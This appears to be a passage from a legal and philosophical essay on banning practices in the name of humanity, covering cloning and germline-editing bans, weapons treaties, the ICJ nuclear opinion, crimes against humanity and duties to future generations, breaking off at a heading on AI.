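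French courts also treat the integrity of the human species as a means of protecting human dignity, as Gün (2026) explains in *The Integrity of the Human Species*. The Conseil constitutionnel recognised dignity as a constitutional principle in *Décision n° 94-343/344 DC* (1994). In *Décision n° 2001-446 DC* (2001), it allowed Parliament to extend the time limit for abortion from ten weeks to twelve, holding that only a practice tending to organise the selection of persons is eugenic and that this change was not. Couples may likewise choose embryos free of a serious disease. Gün observes that the law never defines the human species. It lists forbidden practices instead, so doctors at least know what to avoid.

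### A treaty to preserve the species

Three US-based health lawyers, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), made the fullest case for a worldwide ban in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, which includes a draft Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. The convention would require states to outlaw starting, or trying to start, a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or with eggs, sperm or embryos carrying a deliberate heritable change. States could not join with reservations, but each would still set its own rules for laboratory research on embryos. A prosecutor would have to prove only what the doctor did, not any danger to the species.

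Annas and colleagues claim that membership of one species is central to human rights. The declarations written after the Second World War gave everyone the same rights because everyone was equally human. On this view, if scientists change what it is to be human, they change the foundation of those rights, and people could lose their protection whether or not they have been altered themselves.

The American law professor Charo (2018), in *Germline Engineering and Human Rights*, thinks this misunderstands both genetics and rights. There is no fixed human genome to preserve, since genes mutate and recombine, and people today carry DNA from Neanderthals and Denisovans. An edit that gave a child a healthy gene variant millions of others already have would not change the range of human traits. Charo accepts that entirely new capacities would be more unsettling, but even then she doubts that rights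 depend on genes. She quotes Peter Mills of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, who thinks rights should extend to any posthuman, or even an artificial intelligence, that could join our moral community.

Coghlan offers defenders of the species a better reply than any based on biology. Theories that base rights on abilities tend to leave out the people who most need protection. The philosopher James Griffin, who bases human rights on agency, accepts that infants and people with severe mental disabilities do not have them. Basing rights on species membership includes everyone, with no test of ability. It also lets people who disagree about God, nature and reason agree on a list of rights, because they need only agree that all humans have them. Philosophers might easily extend these rights to posthumans, but Coghlan cites the bitter disputes over abortion, embryo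 research and animals as reasons to doubt that voters would.

Charo is right about the genome, but that point answers only people who think the genome has a proper form. The political worry is about how people would treat others who had been deliberately made visibly different. History offers little support to either side. Sharing a species did not prevent slavery or the Holocaust, but people who fought racism relied heavily on the idea of a single humanity, and a 1978 UNESCO declaration on race affirmed that all human beings belong to one species.

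The second part of the argument, according to Annas and colleagues, is that no individual, nation or corporation has the "moral or legal warrant" to alter the species, just as no scientist may design a virus that could kill large numbers of people. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a lethal virus, like the mirror-image bacteria that some biologists want to prohibit, could spread by itself, while an edited gene spreads only when people have children. If clinics edited a thousand embryos a year and every one led to a birth, those children would be about one in 130,000 of the world's newborns. Charo likewise argues that a limited number of edits would have little effect on how common any trait is worldwide.

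Defenders of a ban can say that every large change starts with a first case, and that there may be no obvious place to stop later. This is a reason to draw a line early, but it assumes that editing will become common, and it does not show that the first doctor to do it has altered the species. Annas and colleagues also accept that altering human reproduction could sometimes benefit everyone. For example, if a catastrophe left all humans sterile, cloning might save them from extinction.

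Annas and colleagues rely on a ban to shift the burden of proof. One version of the precautionary principle requires those who propose a dangerous activity to show that it is more likely to help than to harm. Under a ban, scientists must persuade lawmakers to change the law before they proceed, rather than proceeding until somebody proves them wrong. That is a sensible reason to begin with a ban, but the draft treaty doesn't specify what evidence would be enough to end it. A US National Academy of Sciences panel, which Annas and colleagues quote, was more definite in the same year. It wanted a legal ban on reproductive cloning, with a scientific review within five years. Lawmakers would reconsider the ban only if cloning seemed likely to be safe and a broad national dialogue suggested that they should.

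Finally, Annas and colleagues argue that a decision affecting all humans should be made by a body that represents everyone on the planet, and they name the United Nations as the only candidate. Two of them later put this more strongly in *Arbitrage, Bioethics, and Cloning* (Isasi and Annas, 2003), writing that "only the world together" could decide whether to lift a global ban. The draft creates a conference of member states but gives no voting rule for lifting the prohibition. If the decision required consensus, a few governments could keep a safe treatment from every patient in the world.

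### Posthumans and the fear of genocide

Annas and colleagues think species-altering genetic engineering concerns the whole world because it risks genocide. If parents can buy better genes, a new species or subspecies may emerge, which would probably regard ordinary people as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary people might also attack first. Annas and colleagues therefore consider species-altering experiments potential "weapons of mass destruction" and the unaccountable genetic engineer a potential bioterrorist. They reject the hope that everyone would have equal access to the improvements, since fewer than a tenth of people had access to modern medical care at the time.

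Bostrom answers this forecast in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005). He expects a continuum of people with different modifications, overlapping with those who have none, rather than two separate species. Modern societies already contain people of very unequal strength and intelligence, and the law forbids the strong from enslaving the weak. He also argues that posthumans could have dignity without reducing ours, and that people could recognise it in both humans and posthumans.

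His comparison with existing inequality is reassuring only if the new differences stay roughly within the present range. But Annas and colleagues have more to prove. They have to show that editing would work, that it would divide people into distinct groups, that those groups would stay apart, and that violence would follow. Each step is possible, but none is close to certain, and a law could prevent most of them without banning the treatment of any embryo. The victims of such a genocide would be individual people, so an argument that rests only on this forecast doesn't need to treat the species as having interests of its own.

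The treaty's drafters did not depend on it, because they thought the danger to children was enough on its own to justify the treaty. At the time, only 3 to 5 per cent of attempts to clone animals led to a successful pregnancy, and a third of the resulting offspring died shortly before or after birth.

### Is dignity more than a slogan?

All these texts use the word "dignity" to connect the person with the species. The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in "Dignity Is a Useless Concept" (2003) that in medical ethics the word means either respect for people and their autonomy or not much. If a clinic experiments on a woman without her consent, the lack of consent fully explains the wrong. A critic of Macklin who calls cloning an affront to dignity, even when the child is healthy and everyone involved agreed, has to explain what else is wrong with it.

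Defenders of the bans reply that dignity expresses the equal standing of all human beings, which no individual can give away. French courts took this view in the dwarf-tossing case. Coghlan describes two versions of dignity in the literature, one that empowers people to make their own choices and one that constrains those choices in the name of shared values. The bans on cloning and editing depend on the second version, which many liberals reject as a basis for restricting rights.

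Coghlan thinks the usual defences of the bans also fail. The legal scholar Roberto Andorno accepts that human rights protect only existing individuals, so he bases the bans on a collective idea of dignity. Coghlan objects that the bans are in human-rights treaties, yet on Andorno's account human rights would have no bearing on a practice that supposedly threatens them. Britta van Beers accuses liberal critics of impoverishing human rights by ignoring their collective side. Coghlan answers that the idea of human rights protecting the species was largely invented in 1997.

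He suggests treating the bans as a way to protect the system of human rights itself. Human-rights treaties already prevent groups from using their freedoms to destroy the freedoms of others, and let governments suspend some rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. If editing would undermine the equality on which human rights depend, nobody could plausibly claim a human right to do it.

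This provides a definite test for bans in the name of humanity, which an appeal to dignity alone does not. A ban would be justified only against changes that endangered "a community based on respect for human rights". The test is hard to meet, because defenders of a permanent ban would have to show that lesser measures, such as strong laws against discrimination, would not work. They would also have to explain why choosing among embryos, which doctors already do, does not pose the same threat. Coghlan concludes that a permanent, absolute ban appears disproportionate.

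### Habermas and the authorship of a life

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas tries to explain, without appealing to a sacred genome, what could be wrong with designing a healthy child. He argues that people can live as equals only if each can see herself as the author of her own life. A person's genes normally come to her by chance, so they reflect nobody else's plan. If her parents had chosen them to suit their own hopes, she would find another person's intention in her own body. Habermas thinks she can dispute her upbringing and partly reject it, but can't do this with her genes. She also can never choose her parents' genes in return, which makes the relationship permanently unequal.

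Habermas calls this an ethics of the species because he thinks equality depends on human beings in general understanding themselves as born rather than made. If that understanding faded, the loss would affect everyone, including people whose genes had not been edited.

Charo doubts that genes are so special, because nutrition, stress and schooling in early childhood can also permanently alter the brain, and a baby cannot contest those either. She prefers the philosopher Joel Feinberg's test of whether a parent's choice widens or narrows what the child can become. An edit that prevents blindness widens the child's options. Habermas can still say that a designed child would feel less free because she knew she had been designed. But a child falsely told that she had been edited would feel the same, so the harm would come from the belief and might fade if editing became ordinary.

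Habermas's argument also supports a narrower ban than Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention. He allows parents to presume a child's consent to the removal of a terrible disease, since hardly anyone would refuse, but Article 13 forbids such a cure if descendants would inherit it.

Cloning is harder to oppose on the grounds of harm to individuals alone, because a cloned child would not otherwise have existed, so there is no life she would have had instead (the non-identity problem). An edited embryo, by contrast, might well have become much the same child without the edit, so the two outcomes can be compared. Jonas, whom Annas and colleagues quote, thought that cloning would still deprive the child of the ignorance in which people freely become who they are, because she would learn too much about herself from watching the person she copied. Her situation differs from that of identical twins,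 who seem to manage, because neither twin has already lived the other's life. Habermas's objection avoids the non-identity problem because it concerns the inequality between people and those who make them, and does not require the child to be worse off than she might have been.

Charo adds evidence from earlier technologies. In the 1970s people feared that prenatal testing would make life worse for children born with Down's syndrome, but inclusion replaced institutional care. Critics also expected IVF to harm relations between parents and children, and embryo testing to be used for trivial reasons. Charo wrote in 2018 that clinics still used embryo tests almost only for serious conditions. That evidence looks weaker now, since American companies have begun selling predictions of embryos' height and intelligence.

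### Britain bans the same births without naming the species

The Nuffield Council's 2018 report, *Genome Editing and Human Reproduction*, concluded that heritable editing could be ethically acceptable, provided that it serves the welfare of the future person and does not increase disadvantage, discrimination or division in society. Neither condition requires anyone to define the human species. The second protects a collective good, but if a clinic broke it, the people who suffered would be those alive at the time.

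British law takes much the same approach. According to Gün, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act never mentions the human species, and British justifications focus on safety, fairness and social consequences. Britain is therefore a useful test of whether the French references to the species are necessary.

| | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Usual justification | Dignity and the integrity of the species | Safety, fairness and social consequences |
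| Reproductive cloning | Crime, up to 30 years in prison | Crime, up to 10 years in prison |
| Cloned embryos for research | Crime | Lawful with a licence |
| Pregnancy with an embryo whose nuclear DNA someone has edited | Unlawful | Unlawful |

Britain banned reproductive cloning quickly, without relying on a theory of the human species. In November 2001, the High Court ruled that existing law did not cover cloned embryos, and within three weeks Parliament made it a crime to place one in a woman. In 2016, the British regulator let researchers edit human embryos in the laboratory but barred them from using the embryos to start a pregnancy.

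So a legislature can justify these bans, at least while the techniques are unsafe, by appealing to the protection of individuals and to social equality. Gün writes that France and Britain prohibit the same practices, which is true of cloned and edited births but not of research. Britain licenses the cloning of embryos for research, but it is a crime in France, punishable by seven years in prison according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale. The phrase "human species" may not explain this difference, since the two countries also differ about embryos, regulation and the role of criminal law.

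The ground for a ban should matter more once a technique becomes safe. In 2015 the British Parliament allowed clinics to replace faulty mitochondria with a donor's, because it judged the benefit to affected families worth the risk. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight children by this method. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have a little DNA of their own, which mothers pass to their children. Girls born this way can therefore pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to their own children. Parliament could reach the same judgment about editing nuclear DNA, but a French legislature that took Article 16-4 literally would still have reason to object, even if trials had shown the editing to be safe.

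### How the United Nations failed to ban cloning

In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations to negotiate a treaty against reproductive cloning. It seemed an easy subject for the first worldwide treaty in bioethics, because no government defended the practice. The French and German delegation said the ban could be "worded in a single sentence". They wanted to postpone the question of research cloning, in which scientists make cloned embryos for stem cells and never start a pregnancy.

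The United States, Spain and the Philippines wanted one treaty against both reproductive and research cloning. American diplomats argued that a partial ban would suggest that research cloning was acceptable. Italy maintained that all cloning was "by its very nature reproductive". Spain argued that both prohibitions protected the same values, so a treaty that banned only reproductive cloning would lose much of its legal basis.

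Isasi and Annas describe several attempted compromises. Mexico suggested a moratorium on all human cloning until a treaty was ready. The Netherlands proposed a permanent ban on reproductive cloning and a ban of up to five years on research cloning. South Korea proposed letting each country opt in or out of the rules on research cloning. By 2003 more than forty states had joined the side now led by the United States and Costa Rica, while Belgium and Britain led a smaller group that wanted to ban reproductive cloning first. In November, Iran moved on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference to postpone the matter for two years, and the UN's legal committee approved the motion by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions. The General Assembly shortened the delay to one year.

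A year later the camps still disagreed, and they gave up on a treaty. On 8 March 2005, the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It asks states to ban all kinds of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. Opponents of embryo research could read this as a complete ban, while governments that saw nothing undignified in such research could read it as permission to continue. Britain still voted against the declaration because of the words "human life" and made clear that its scientists would continue their research.

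The treaty failed because governments agreed to forbid reproductive cloning but disagreed about why. For those concerned about the danger to cloned children or to the species, a ban on births was enough. Those who wanted to protect human life from the embryo onwards saw the same ban as permission to destroy embryos. Their different reasons led them to want different texts, although supporters of a prohibition often hope that people can back the same text for different reasons. The failure may have mattered little in practice. Isasi and Annas noted that no country had offered to host reproductive cloning, and thought there might be a de facto international ban without a treaty.

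### Editing after 2018

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Charo objected that the experiment met no compelling medical need, that the preparatory research was inadequate, and that He Jiankui had recruited the parents and obtained their consent improperly. These are all wrongs to the family, and objecting to them hardly requires an appeal to the interests of the species.

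In 2020, the French ethics committee called for an international moratorium because of the scientific uncertainty. It added that keeping the care of individuals separate from a eugenic project of transforming the species would remain a "major ethical issue" even if the uncertainty fell. That distinction would allow more than Article 13 does, because a doctor who prevents one child's disease is caring for an individual even if the child's descendants inherit the change.

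European governments did not amend the treaty. The Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022) record that its bioethics committee reviewed the science and ethics and found that the conditions for changing the article "were not met". The Council clarified that laboratories may study edited embryos with approval but may not use them to start a pregnancy. It also limited "preventive" and "therapeutic" purposes to recognised diseases, which rules out enhancement even where descendants would not inherit it.

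Most of the debate elsewhere has moved to safety and oversight. The organisers of an international summit in London in 2023 called heritable editing unacceptable "at this time", and three professional and industry bodies in gene therapy asked in May 2025 for a ten-year moratorium. Coghlan regrets this shift, arguing that reports discussing only risks and governance avoid the question of what people want humanity to become. Gün's account of a conference in May 2026 suggests that lawyers have not settled that question either. International law still condemns cloning and eugenics without defining the species it protects, and Gün finds in it "a shared ethical intuition" instead of a definition.

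In late 2025, a San Francisco company called Preventive announced that it had raised nearly $30 million to study whether heritable editing could safely prevent disease. The company promised not to proceed unless the research showed that editing was safe. If it is safe, a moratorium based on danger to children will have met one of its conditions for ending, but Article 13 will still forbid the treatment.

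## What has international law banned in the name of humanity?

Weapons law invoked humanity long before bioethics did, but at first the word meant mercy toward wounded soldiers. In 1868 a group of mostly European states gave up exploding bullets lighter than 400 grams, declaring that weapons which "uselessly aggravate the suffering of disabled men" were contrary to the laws of humanity. Humankind as a whole became a concern after Hiroshima. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, recounts that the UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created a commission to recommend how to eliminate atomic weapons.

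Treaties and courts have often described humankind as being in danger, but they have seldom used that danger to decide what governments may not do. Prohibitions usually depend on harm to states or to particular people. The word "humanity" has had more effect on who may object than on what is banned, because it gives foreign courts and distant governments a say in conduct that would once have been a state's own business.

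### Germ weapons and "all mankind"

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. It has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). In the preamble, the states declare that they are determined, "for the sake of all mankind", to exclude completely the possibility of anyone using germs or toxins as weapons.

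Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states ever to develop, produce, stockpile or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may grow a flask of anthrax to test a vaccine, but it may not grow a tonne, because no vaccine test needs that much. Since the rule depends on purpose and not on a list of banned germs, it already covers organisms that scientists have yet to discover or make. Enforcing it requires finding out what the agents are for, but the treaty created no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation.

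The Biological Weapons Convention restricts pathogens according to the purpose for which they are held, regardless of the danger they pose to humanity. Two laboratories, one American and one Russian, may lawfully keep the smallpox virus because they hold it for research, even though it killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. A state that made a weapon from a wheat fungus would breach the convention, even though the fungus would be unlikely to cause human extinction.

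Protecting mankind may not have been the main reason for the ban on biological weapons. Evans (2021), in *Questioning the status of the treaty on the prohibition of nuclear weapons*, classes both the convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 as treaties that mostly served the security of states. Once the major military powers saw little use for such weapons, they had an interest in preventing others from using them against their own forces. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, he remarked that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction", but it was easier for him to give them up because he still had thousands of nuclear warheads. The phrase "for the sake of all mankind" also reappears in the chemical treaty, although hardly anyone thought nerve gas could kill everybody.

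That is a better explanation of why the powers wanted a ban than of the ban's terms. Many states had joined the 1925 protocol against gas and germ warfare while reserving the right to retaliate in kind. The 1972 treaty allows no stockpile even for retaliation, so it protects the civilians of an enemy that has already used germs. Evans denies only that humanitarian concern came first, not that it had some influence. But concern for those civilians is still an individual-level ground.

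### Artificial earthquakes

Governments have also banned weapons that did not exist. In the 1960s and early 1970s, American aircraft seeded clouds over Indochina to lengthen the rainy season and wash out enemy supply routes. Diplomats worried that artificial earthquakes, tidal waves and altered ocean currents might come next. FAS's *Environmental Modification Convention* records that in July 1972 the US government renounced hostile climate modification, even if it later proved feasible. The General Assembly endorsed the convention in 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions, and the US Senate approved it by 98 to 0.

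The United Nations' 1976 convention against hostile environmental modification aims, according to its preamble, to eliminate "the dangers to mankind" from such use. However, Article I forbids only damage to "any other State Party". A member that deliberately ruined the harvests of a country outside the treaty would not breach that article, even though the people left hungry are part of mankind. Nor would a member breach it through a peaceful project that accidentally wrecked the climate for everyone, because the treaty does not prohibit peaceful uses.

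The treaty's ban applies only if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. *A Sleeping Giant* (2024), an article on the treaty, notes that many people have considered this threshold extremely high. It is very low, though, compared with the standard in the preamble. The negotiators recorded understandings of these terms, which UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* describes as part of the negotiating record but not of the treaty text. They define "widespread" as several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" as about a season, so an artificial drought across one English county could qualify.

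Mankind therefore appears in the treaty's stated reason but not in its rule. This concern for mankind has a slight effect on enforcement, since any member that suspects a breach may complain to the UN Security Council, whether or not it is the victim. But a permanent member of the Council could veto any action.

### The World Court and the end of civilisation

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The court responded with an advisory opinion, which is not binding but carries great authority. The International Court of Justice (1996) accepted that nuclear weapons could "destroy all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet", and that their use would seriously endanger future generations.

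The judges held that they had to keep the danger in mind while applying existing rules, and they went through those rules in turn. They did not conclude from the danger that such a weapon must be unlawful.

In 1996, the International Court of Justice found no treaty that banned nuclear weapons everywhere. The treaties against poison did not cover them, because states had always understood those treaties to apply to weapons that mainly poison or asphyxiate. The court found no ban in customary law either. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war for fifty years, but the nuclear powers and their allies had openly relied on the threat of using them throughout that time.

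The law of self-defence requires a proportionate response. Some states argued that nuclear exchanges were so likely to escalate that even a first step could not be proportionate. This danger to everyone might have decided the case, but the Court did not find it "necessary to embark upon the quantification of such risks". It left them for governments to bear in mind.

The laws of war were the most promising source of a ban. Armies may not use weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, or that make soldiers suffer needlessly. The Court thought nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with these rules. Britain had argued that a small warhead fired at warships on the high seas might kill comparatively few civilians. The Court observed that no government defending such limited uses had shown that they would not escalate. But the Court lacked enough information to be certain that every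 use would break the rules.

Finally, the Court recalled that every state has a fundamental right to survive. It concluded that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be unlawful, but that it could not say whether this held in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, which passed on President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote. The seven who voted against it were not all defenders of nuclear weapons, since three of them, Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, also rejected the finding that international law contained no comprehensive ban.

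The Court had weighed a state's survival against the rules that protect soldiers and civilians, but it had not directly asked whether one state's survival could outweigh humanity's. Bedjaoui (1996), in *Declaration of President Bedjaoui*, addressed that question, calling it "quite foolhardy" to put the survival of a state unhesitatingly above that of mankind, given how easily nuclear war escalates. He denied that the Court had left open the possibility of lawful use, though it seems to have done so by not settling the question.

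*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (1996) gives the best legal argument for treating human survival as a rule in its own right. States have rights only within a legal order, and that order needs people: "A world without people is a world without States." The UN Charter never promised that mankind would continue, but it was written on that assumption. No right under the Charter could therefore include a right to end the world it was meant to serve. Shahabuddeen also thought a state needed positive permission for an act with consequences on this scale, whereas lawyers since the *Lotus* case of 1927 have often presumed that a state may do whatever international law does not forbid.

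I find no gap in this reasoning as applied to an all-out nuclear war, which no theory of self-defence could justify.

The argument is less decisive about a single warhead fired at a submarine, which would end the world only through a chain of later decisions by other people. Shahabuddeen doubted that anyone had proved such exceptions safe, while his colleagues were not certain that all of them were unsafe. Much of the disagreement was about which of these had to be proved.

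### The treaty that bans the bomb

In 2017, states without nuclear weapons adopted the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, creating the ban that the Court had been unable to find in existing law. Its members may never develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Possession is a breach whatever the owner intends, so this treaty is closer to a capability prohibition than the treaty on biological weapons is.

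The preamble to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons includes almost every available ground for a ban. It refers to "the security of all humanity" and to grave implications for human survival. It also cites the suffering of the *hibakusha* (survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki), the effects of radiation on women and girls, harm to indigenous peoples, food security, and the security interests of states.

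Many commentators call the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons "humanitarian disarmament", meaning that it puts people rather than states at the centre. The campaign for it did the same. At conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014, delegates heard survivors describe what had happened to them, and the physician Ira Helfand presented a climate model in which a limited nuclear exchange led to worldwide starvation. Evans accepts all this but argues that commentators have overlooked how far the treaty also serves the security of states. Neither description quite provides a ground based on humanity as a whole, since Evans's concerns states and the humanitarian one mostly concerns victims. Article 6, for example, obliges members to give medical care and psychological support to individuals harmed by nuclear use or testing.

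The withdrawal clause in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is evidence that national interests come before human survival. A member may leave on a year's notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its country's "supreme interests", though not while it is at war. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar clause with three months' notice. If these treaties are meant to stop anyone gambling with human survival, it is odd that a government can leave to protect its own interests. Such clauses are standard in arms control, and governments might not sign without them, but that confirms that governments put their national interests first.

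The treaty also binds none of the governments that have nuclear weapons. NTI, an American organisation working on nuclear threats, records that every nuclear-armed state and most NATO members boycotted the negotiations. The campaigner Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*, counted 75 members and 25 further signatories in September 2026. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged the rest to ratify at the first review conference, which opened in New York on 30 November. The practical progress there concerned specific victims rather than humanity as a whole. Governments agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating a trust fund for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

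### How a crime against some people can wrong everyone

Lawyers at Nuremberg in 1945 needed a charge for atrocities that a government had committed against its own citizens, which the traditional laws of war did not cover. They called these atrocities "crimes against humanity". Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, the term covers murder, enslavement, torture and similar acts committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack directed against a civilian population. The attack must follow the policy of a state or organisation.

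The victims of a crime against humanity are particular people, so philosophers have asked why the crime is against humanity. Suppose a militia kills a baker because he belongs to a despised minority. Any other member of the group would have served the killers as well. Larry May argues in *Crimes Against Humanity* (2005) that humanity has an interest in its members not being treated as interchangeable. He would normally allow an international trial only where the harm is group-based in this sense, or where a state or other organised group is behind it. He adds that a state that cannot or will not protect its people loses its claim to be free from outside interference.

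David Luban argues in "A Theory of Crimes Against Humanity" (2004) that these crimes are fundamentally political. People cannot live outside political communities, yet any political community can turn on some of its members. In a crime against humanity, an organised power sets out to destroy people under its control because of the group they belong to. Everyone has an interest in suppressing such crimes because everyone has to live under some organised power. On this account the danger to everyone is real, though a citizen of a stable democracy might reasonably think her own risk small.

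In "Crimes Against Humanity and the Limits of International Criminal Law" (2012), Massimo Renzo explains these crimes without requiring that they endanger anyone but the victim. He argues that the perpetrator denies the victim's status as a human being, and must answer for that to all other human beings, much as a burglar answers to his fellow citizens. On this account, the attack need not be widespread, and some single violations of basic rights would qualify, which makes the category much broader than the Rome Statute's.

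In "A Defense of International Criminal Law" (2004), Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman object that humanity is not the victim of international crimes. They argue that foreigners may step in when a state has failed to protect its people's basic rights, even if the rest of the world is unharmed. A massacre in one country may leave people on another continent as safe as before. There is also something distasteful about telling a victim's widow that the real injury was to mankind.

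This objection is a bigger problem for May than for Renzo. When prosecutors in California bring a case in the name of the People, "the People" refers to the body to which the accused must answer, not to the victim. If "humanity" works in the same way, it explains why a court in The Hague may try a man for what he did in his own country, but it doesn't support the idea that the species has interests separate from those of its members.

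Neither these accounts nor the crimes themselves were designed for a danger to everyone. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such". The International Court of Justice noted in 1996 that using nuclear weapons would be genocide only if that intent was present. Someone who killed all of humanity without caring which groups people belonged to might not be guilty of genocide. If they did it by accident, they would also not have directed an attack against a civilian population, which crimes against humanity require.

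### Postericide

McKinnon's proposed crime of postericide would fill this gap because it would cover reckless conduct capable of bringing about humanity's near extinction, even if the perpetrator hated no one and singled out no group. She argues that international criminal law already rests on moral commitments that should lead it to protect present and future people from dangers on this scale.

An offence of endangering all of humanity would be a natural extension of existing law in one respect. If humanity may hold a person to account for harming some of its members, it may presumably do the same to someone who endangers them all. The offence needs a justification that appeals to humanity as a whole only if it is also meant to secure the births that extinction would prevent.

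The word "fit" leaves unclear whether conduct must be able to cause near extinction by itself or need only contribute to it. An engineered plague might be able to cause it alone. But McKinnon was also thinking of climate change, and in a 2019 article for the *UNESCO Courier* she called for climate deniers to be prosecuted for postericide. A lobbyist who spreads doubt about climate science contributes to the danger only through the choices of millions of voters, drivers and ministers. If contributing is enough, the crime may cover a great many people, including some who have only argued badly, but requiring the conduct to be sufficient by itself may leave very few people to charge.

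Adding the crime to the Rome Statute would require the support of two-thirds of the member states, and the International Criminal Court could not then try nationals of a member that refused the amendment. The court also tries only people, not companies, a difficulty Oscar Pearce raises in a post on the international-law blog *Opinio Juris*. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Pearce thinks the court's rules on jurisdiction and cooperation are worth studying for a treaty on advanced AI, but that states are unlikely to let an international criminal court try cases of dangerous AI development.

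### Heritage, concern and obligations owed to all

Outside criminal law, humanity appears in three doctrines that are easy to confuse. They differ in what they let a state do.

| Doctrine | Main example | What a state may do | What it does not provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common heritage | The deep seabed | Mine with permission from an international authority, and share in the benefits | A general ban on exploitation |
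| Common concern | Climate change | Raise the matter as legitimate international business | Specific duties or a right to sue |
| Obligation owed to all | The ban on genocide | Demand that another state stop, without being its victim | A court with power to hear the case |

The principle of common heritage is about property. In 1967 Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, proposed that the deep seabed should belong to mankind, so that rich countries could not divide it up. Under the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, no state may claim any part of the seabed beyond national waters, and an International Seabed Authority acts "on behalf of mankind as a whole". The Authority is the strongest institution in international law that represents humanity, and part of its job is to issue mining permits. UNESCO has described the human genome as humanity's heritage "in a symbolic sense", but did not create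 a comparable institution for it.

In 1988 Malta tried to have the climate recognised as common heritage too. Other governments objected to what that might imply about ownership and agreed on "common concern" instead, a phrase used in the 1992 UN climate convention and again in the 2015 Paris Agreement. A government can no longer dismiss questions about its emissions as interference in its domestic affairs, but what it must do about those emissions depends on the treaties' other provisions.

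Obligations owed to the international community as a whole have more force, because every state has a legal interest in them. The World Court recognised such obligations in the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, giving the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination as examples. In 2025 it added duties to protect the climate. Under the UN International Law Commission's articles of 2001, which states and courts treat as largely reflecting the law, any state may demand that a breach stop and that the victims receive reparation. Lawyers still disagree about whether it may also impose sanctions that would otherwise be illegal.

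A similar principle applies among the members of a treaty, and countries have used it to bring cases in court. The Gambia, a small West African country, sued Myanmar over its treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In 2022 the World Court rejected Myanmar's objection that The Gambia could not sue because it had suffered no special injury.

In 1996 all fourteen judges of the International Court of Justice agreed that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion. Judge Bedjaoui thought states owed this duty to all. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, brought cases against nine nuclear-armed states for failing to meet it. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, so only those three cases went ahead. The Court dismissed them in 2016 because it found that the parties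 had no legal dispute when the cases were filed.

An obligation owed to everyone must come from a treaty or from custom, and a danger to everyone is not enough to create one. A state can argue about who may enforce a duty only once that duty exists. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous project abroad could not rely on this doctrine until it could name the rule that the project broke.

### Promises to people who do not yet exist

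In 1996 the World Court described the environment as the living space of human beings, "including generations unborn". Several declarations have since proposed duties to those generations, but none is binding.

Legal experts adopted the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations in February 2023. The experts say the principles state what human rights law already requires, but governments don't have to accept that reading. The principles define future generations as those that do not yet exist "but will exist". Under this definition, if humanity died out next year, there would be no future generations whose rights had been violated.

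The UN Declaration on Future Generations has much wider political backing. Governments adopted it without a vote in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, in which they acknowledged "rising catastrophic and existential risks". The declaration commits them to consider the interests of future generations when making decisions, but provides no way to enforce that commitment.

UNESCO's members adopted the Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations in November 1997, a day after the declaration on the genome. Under Article 3, present generations should strive for "the maintenance and perpetuation of humankind", with respect for the dignity of each person. Under Article 6, scientific and technological progress should not in any way compromise the preservation of the human species. The declaration therefore gives an explicit ground for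 limiting technology to protect humanity as a whole, without requiring an identifiable victim, but it isn't legally binding.

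## Do the precedents carry over to AI?

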